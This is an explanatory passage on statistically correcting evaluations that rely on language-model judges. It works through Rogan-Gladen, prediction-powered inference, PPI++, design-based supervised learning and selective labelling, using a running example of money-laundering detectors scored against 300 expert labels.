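Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other systems.

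It needs two rates from the items with both labels. Sensitivity is how often the model counts the detector as right when the experts do, here 76.5 / 88, or 86.9 percent. Specificity is how often the model counts it as wrong when the experts do, here 7.5 / 12, or 62.5 percent. Then

true score = (measured score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.81 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.869 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.88

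The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that carry no information. Here it is 0.49, so dividing by it roughly doubles any error in the numerator. The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The evaluator would have got a more precise estimate from the 300 expert labels alone, which give a standard error of 1.9 points.

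Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction beats using the expert labels alone. Under their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85.4 percent, even with unlimited model labels. Just above that level, the correction helps only for systems that score near 50 percent. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did.

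The correction still works when the share of positives changes. Suppose a labeller finds 80 percent of launderers and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent accounts. If it flags 5 percent of a new set of accounts, the true share of launderers is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8 percent. This holds even if half the accounts used to measure the error rates were launderers.

But the correction fails if the error rates change, and the resulting error is much larger, relative to the true share, when launderers are rare. Suppose the true share of launderers is 0.1 percent and the rate of wrong flags rises from 2 to 2.5 percent. The corrected estimate is then 0.74 percent, about seven times the true share. If the rate falls to 1.5 percent instead, the estimate is negative.

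Error rates can also differ between two detectors tested on the same transactions. A second detector might be right only 80 percent of the time and share half its mistakes with the labeller. It would then score 84 percent against the model's labels. Correcting that score with the first detector's sensitivity and specificity would give 94 percent, so the second detector would appear 6 points better than the first even though it is worse.

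Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with its uncertainty, before using the same correction for both.

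Evaluators of transaction detectors can easily avoid this problem. The experts label the transactions rather than the detector's output, so the same 300 labels can score any number of detectors, each with its own error rates. A judge that grades written investigation reports takes more expert work to correct, because experts have to grade a sample of each new system's reports.

The correction also needs enough examples of both outcomes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged none of the 23 defects that people confirmed, and the formula can't recover them because there are no flags to adjust.

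The correction can be worthwhile even when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. At those rates, the correction hardly changes a measured frequency of 20 percent but lowers a measured 6 percent to 3.3 percent, so even a good judge can make something rare appear nearly twice as common as it is.

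### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It measures the average gap between the experts' score and the model's score on the 300 transactions, then adds that gap to the model's score on the 10,000:

corrected score = 81 + (88 − 81) = 88 percent

The estimate will be right on average whatever pattern the model's errors follow, even one that favours a particular detector, provided the expert sample comes from the same population as the rest of the accounts. For example, suppose a labeller finds 80 percent of launderers and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent accounts. If half the accounts in the expert sample are launderers, it flags 41 percent of them, which is 9 points too low. Among the remaining accounts it flags 5 percent, and adding 9 points gives an estimate of 14 percent,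 when the true share is 3.8 percent.

The variance of the estimate has one part from the 10,000 model labels and another from the 300 gaps:

variance = 0.81 × 0.19 / 10,000 + (0.16 − 0.07²) / 300 = 0.000015 + 0.000517 = 0.000532

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 2.3 points. For the expert labels alone, the variance is 0.88 × 0.12 / 300, or 0.000352, and the standard error is 1.9 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the expert sample is random. But in this example it is still less precise than using the expert labels alone.

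This is because the detector is usually right, so its score varies less from one transaction to the next than the gap between the two sets of labels does. For this detector, the plain method would help only if the experts and the model disagreed on less than about 11 percent of transactions. For a detector that is right only half the time, the method would help even if they disagreed on 16 percent.

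### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by adding a weight, *λ*, that controls how much the model's labels count:

corrected score = experts' score on the 300 + *λ* × (model's score on the 10,000 − model's score on the 300)

When *λ* is 1, this is the plain method, and when *λ* is 0, the estimate uses only the expert labels. Suppose the detector had scored 79 percent on the 300 by the model's labels, but still 81 percent on the 10,000. That would suggest that the 300 were slightly harder than average, so the 88 percent score from the expert labels should go up a little. The plain method would add the full 2 points. The tuned method adds less, because the model's labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

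The best weight depends on the covariance between the two sets of verdicts on the detector, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

covariance = 0.765 − 0.88 × 0.81 = 0.0522

*λ* = 0.0522 / (1.03 × 0.81 × 0.19) = 0.33

The 1.03 is 1 + 300 / 10,000, and allows for the model's labels being limited in number too. The variance is then

0.000352 − 0.33 × 0.0522 / 300 = 0.000295

which gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Experts working alone would need 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.000295, or about 358 labels, to be as precise.

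| Method | Estimated score | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 81 percent | 0.4 points | not comparable, because the estimate is biased |
| Rogan-Gladen | 88 percent | 4.3 points | 58 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 88 percent | 2.3 points | 198 |
| Expert labels alone | 88 percent | 1.9 points | 300 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 88 percent | 1.7 points | 358 |

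So 10,000 model labels are as useful as 58 expert labels. At half an hour per transaction, they save 29 hours of expert time. That is worthwhile if the model is cheap to run, but experts are still needed.

Chen and colleagues showed that, with large samples, no other method can do better than the tuned one when the labels are yes-or-no and the method uses no other information about each item. Using more information might help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes using a model's labels only on items where they seem likely to be useful. The paper tests this on GPT-5.2's predictions of which chatbot answer people preferred, which were correct 68 percent of the time. The test uses a classifier trained to predict where GPT-5.2 would agree with people.

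Ordinary prediction-powered inference also assumes that the evaluator fixes the sampling plan in advance. If early expert labels influence which cases the experts label next, the usual confidence interval may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to this situation for ranking language models.

### Why better methods can't save much more

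More model labels would barely help in the example. Even with an unlimited number, the 300 expert labels would be worth only 360. Dorner and colleagues proved that the most any unbiased method can multiply the value of the expert labels by is

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the experts' and the model's verdicts on the detector. Here *ρ*² is 0.17, so the limit is 1.2.

They also proved that *ρ*² is at most one half if the labeller agrees with the experts no more often than the detector is right. The model labels can then at most double the effective number of expert labels. The example meets this condition, since the labeller's agreement is 84 percent and the detector's score is 88 percent.

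A case close to the limit shows why. Suppose a detector and the labeller are each wrong on 1 percent of transactions. At best, the labeller catches all of the detector's mistakes, and its own errors all fall on transactions the detector got right. Half of the mistakes it flags are then false alarms, and even this labeller multiplies the value of the expert labels by only 1.98.

High agreement between a model labeller and experts doesn't guarantee that fewer expert labels will be needed. Suppose experts would judge a detector right on 91 percent of transactions, and the labeller calls it right on a random 91 percent. Their verdicts will match about 84 percent of the time (0.91² + 0.09²), but the labeller's verdicts contain no information about where the detector went wrong.

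The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of items for experts to label, and a method that doesn't use the content of each item. Dorner and colleagues found that, under a similar condition, the factor-of-two limit also applies to prediction-powered inference when the labeller gives probabilities. In their tests of leading models, dividing the items into groups before sampling rarely exceeded a factor of two.

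The assumption about accuracy is the most likely to fail. If the labeller makes half as many mistakes as the detector, the limit rises from two to four. This could happen in money laundering, because a detector has to judge a payment when it arrives, while a labeller can look at where the money went over the following months. We would need the expert sample to check whether a labeller uses that hindsight well.

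In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the best possible gain was usually below two, and often well below. The clear exception was when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Newer models are much better judges, but they also have to grade newer systems, and the theorem depends only on whether the judge is more accurate than the system it grades.

### Correcting research findings

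A few expert labels can also correct research findings that rest on model labels. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study of this kind with labels that were 90 percent accurate. Without correction, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

Their solution, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected number. A program first predicts the expert's label for every item from the model's label and other information. For items that an expert labelled, it then adds the prediction error, divided by the item's chance of selection:

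corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose the program gives an account a 0.2 probability of laundering, and the account has a 1 in 10 chance of going to an expert. If an expert labels it a launderer, its corrected value is 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.1, or 8.2. The value exceeds 1 because the account also stands in for similar accounts that no expert saw. If the sampling were repeated many times, this account would have the value 8.2 a tenth of the time and 0.2 otherwise, which averages to 1, the expert's label. The researcher then uses these corrected values in the analysis in place of the labels.

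The evaluator can therefore send more of the doubtful accounts to experts, as long as every account has a known chance of selection above zero. RiskTagger's dataset would fail this condition for anyone studying the whole theft, because accounts that the trace never reached had no chance of selection. Egami and colleagues also exclude cases where the target population isn't available when the experts label, so a sample from this year's thefts can't correct labels for next year's.

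In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) set out conditions for using language models in economic research. When a model predicts an outcome, its training data must not overlap with the researcher's test data. To avoid overlap, they suggest using a model with fixed, published weights and testing it only on material from after its release.

Researchers who use a model to measure something, as they do when it labels data, need a validation sample labelled by people. Like Baumann and colleagues, Ludwig and colleagues found that results could change with the model or the prompt, and without a validation sample there was no way to tell from the data which result was right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judges that compare two outputs. If a judge prefers longer answers, researchers can't tell from its comparisons alone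 whether the longer answers are better, but they can test this with a few trusted labels.

Hansen objects that the human labels may be wrong too. Averaging several people's labels removes their errors only if there are many people and the errors cancel out. Hansen also cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowdworkers used language models to do their tasks, so a "human" validation sample may include model labels. The objection is fair for all the methods above because they leave the experts' own mistakes in place, so the 88 percent in the example is still only the detector's agreement with experts.

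### Letting the model label only the cases it is sure of

Some evaluators need reliable labels for individual accounts, which a corrected total doesn't provide. Selective labelling keeps the model's label where its confidence is high and sends the other cases to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the kept labels come with a statistical guarantee of agreement with human labels.

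The evaluator chooses a maximum rate of disagreement with people, such as 10 percent, and collects a calibration set of human labels. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it calculates the highest disagreement rate that is plausible given the calibration set, and stops before that rate exceeds the maximum.

Suppose a strict threshold keeps 200 of the 500 cases, and the model disagrees with people on 10 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 5 percent and the upper limit is about 7.6 percent, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold keeps 300 cases with 27 disagreements. The observed rate is 9 percent, but the upper limit is about 11.5 percent, so it fails.

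The method guarantees that, in at least 90 percent of calibration sets, the chosen threshold will keep disagreement on new cases below the maximum. The 90 percent can also be adjusted. In 1,000 trials on Chatbot Arena data with a target of 85 percent agreement, the method met the target 91 percent of the time and labelled 63 percent of the cases. When GPT-4 had to label every case, it agreed with people on only about 78 percent of them.

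The results depend heavily on how the evaluator measures confidence. When Jung and colleagues asked models how sure they were, the models greatly overstated their confidence. The researchers instead prompted the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's past labels, and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. The cases that the models were not confident enough to label were also harder for people, who agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time on those cases and 90 percent on the rest.

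For laundering, the main weakness is that the guarantee covers the average across all the cases the model keeps. A model that cleared 8,000 accounts, including 80 that belong to launderers, would easily meet a 95 percent target. Nobody would review those 80 if the model had labelled them with high confidence, and a detector that also missed them would be scored as correct.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and applying the threshold to answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time, which is encouraging, but the answers weren't designed to fool the judge. Launderers who learn that round amounts attract attention can switch to irregular ones, and the model may then label their accounts innocent with high confidence.

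Leaving out the cases that the model passes on could also distort the evaluation. Suppose a detector is right on 94 percent of the 7,000 transactions where the labeller is confident and on 74 percent of the other 3,000. Its true score is 88 percent, but its score on the confident cases alone would be 94 percent.

An evaluator can deal with part of this by having experts label all 3,000 uncertain transactions and a random 300 of the confident ones. Every transaction then has a known chance of expert review, so design-based supervised learning can correct the total. Repeating the random check regularly would also give some warning when launderers change their methods, although a sample of 300 would include few laundering transactions if laundering is rare.

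This is an expensive way to get a single score. If experts disagreed with 5 percent of the confident labels, the standard error would be about 0.9 points. If the same 3,300 expert labels went to randomly chosen transactions, it would be about 0.5 points, without using the model. Selective labelling makes more sense when the aim is an answer key in which most individual labels are right.
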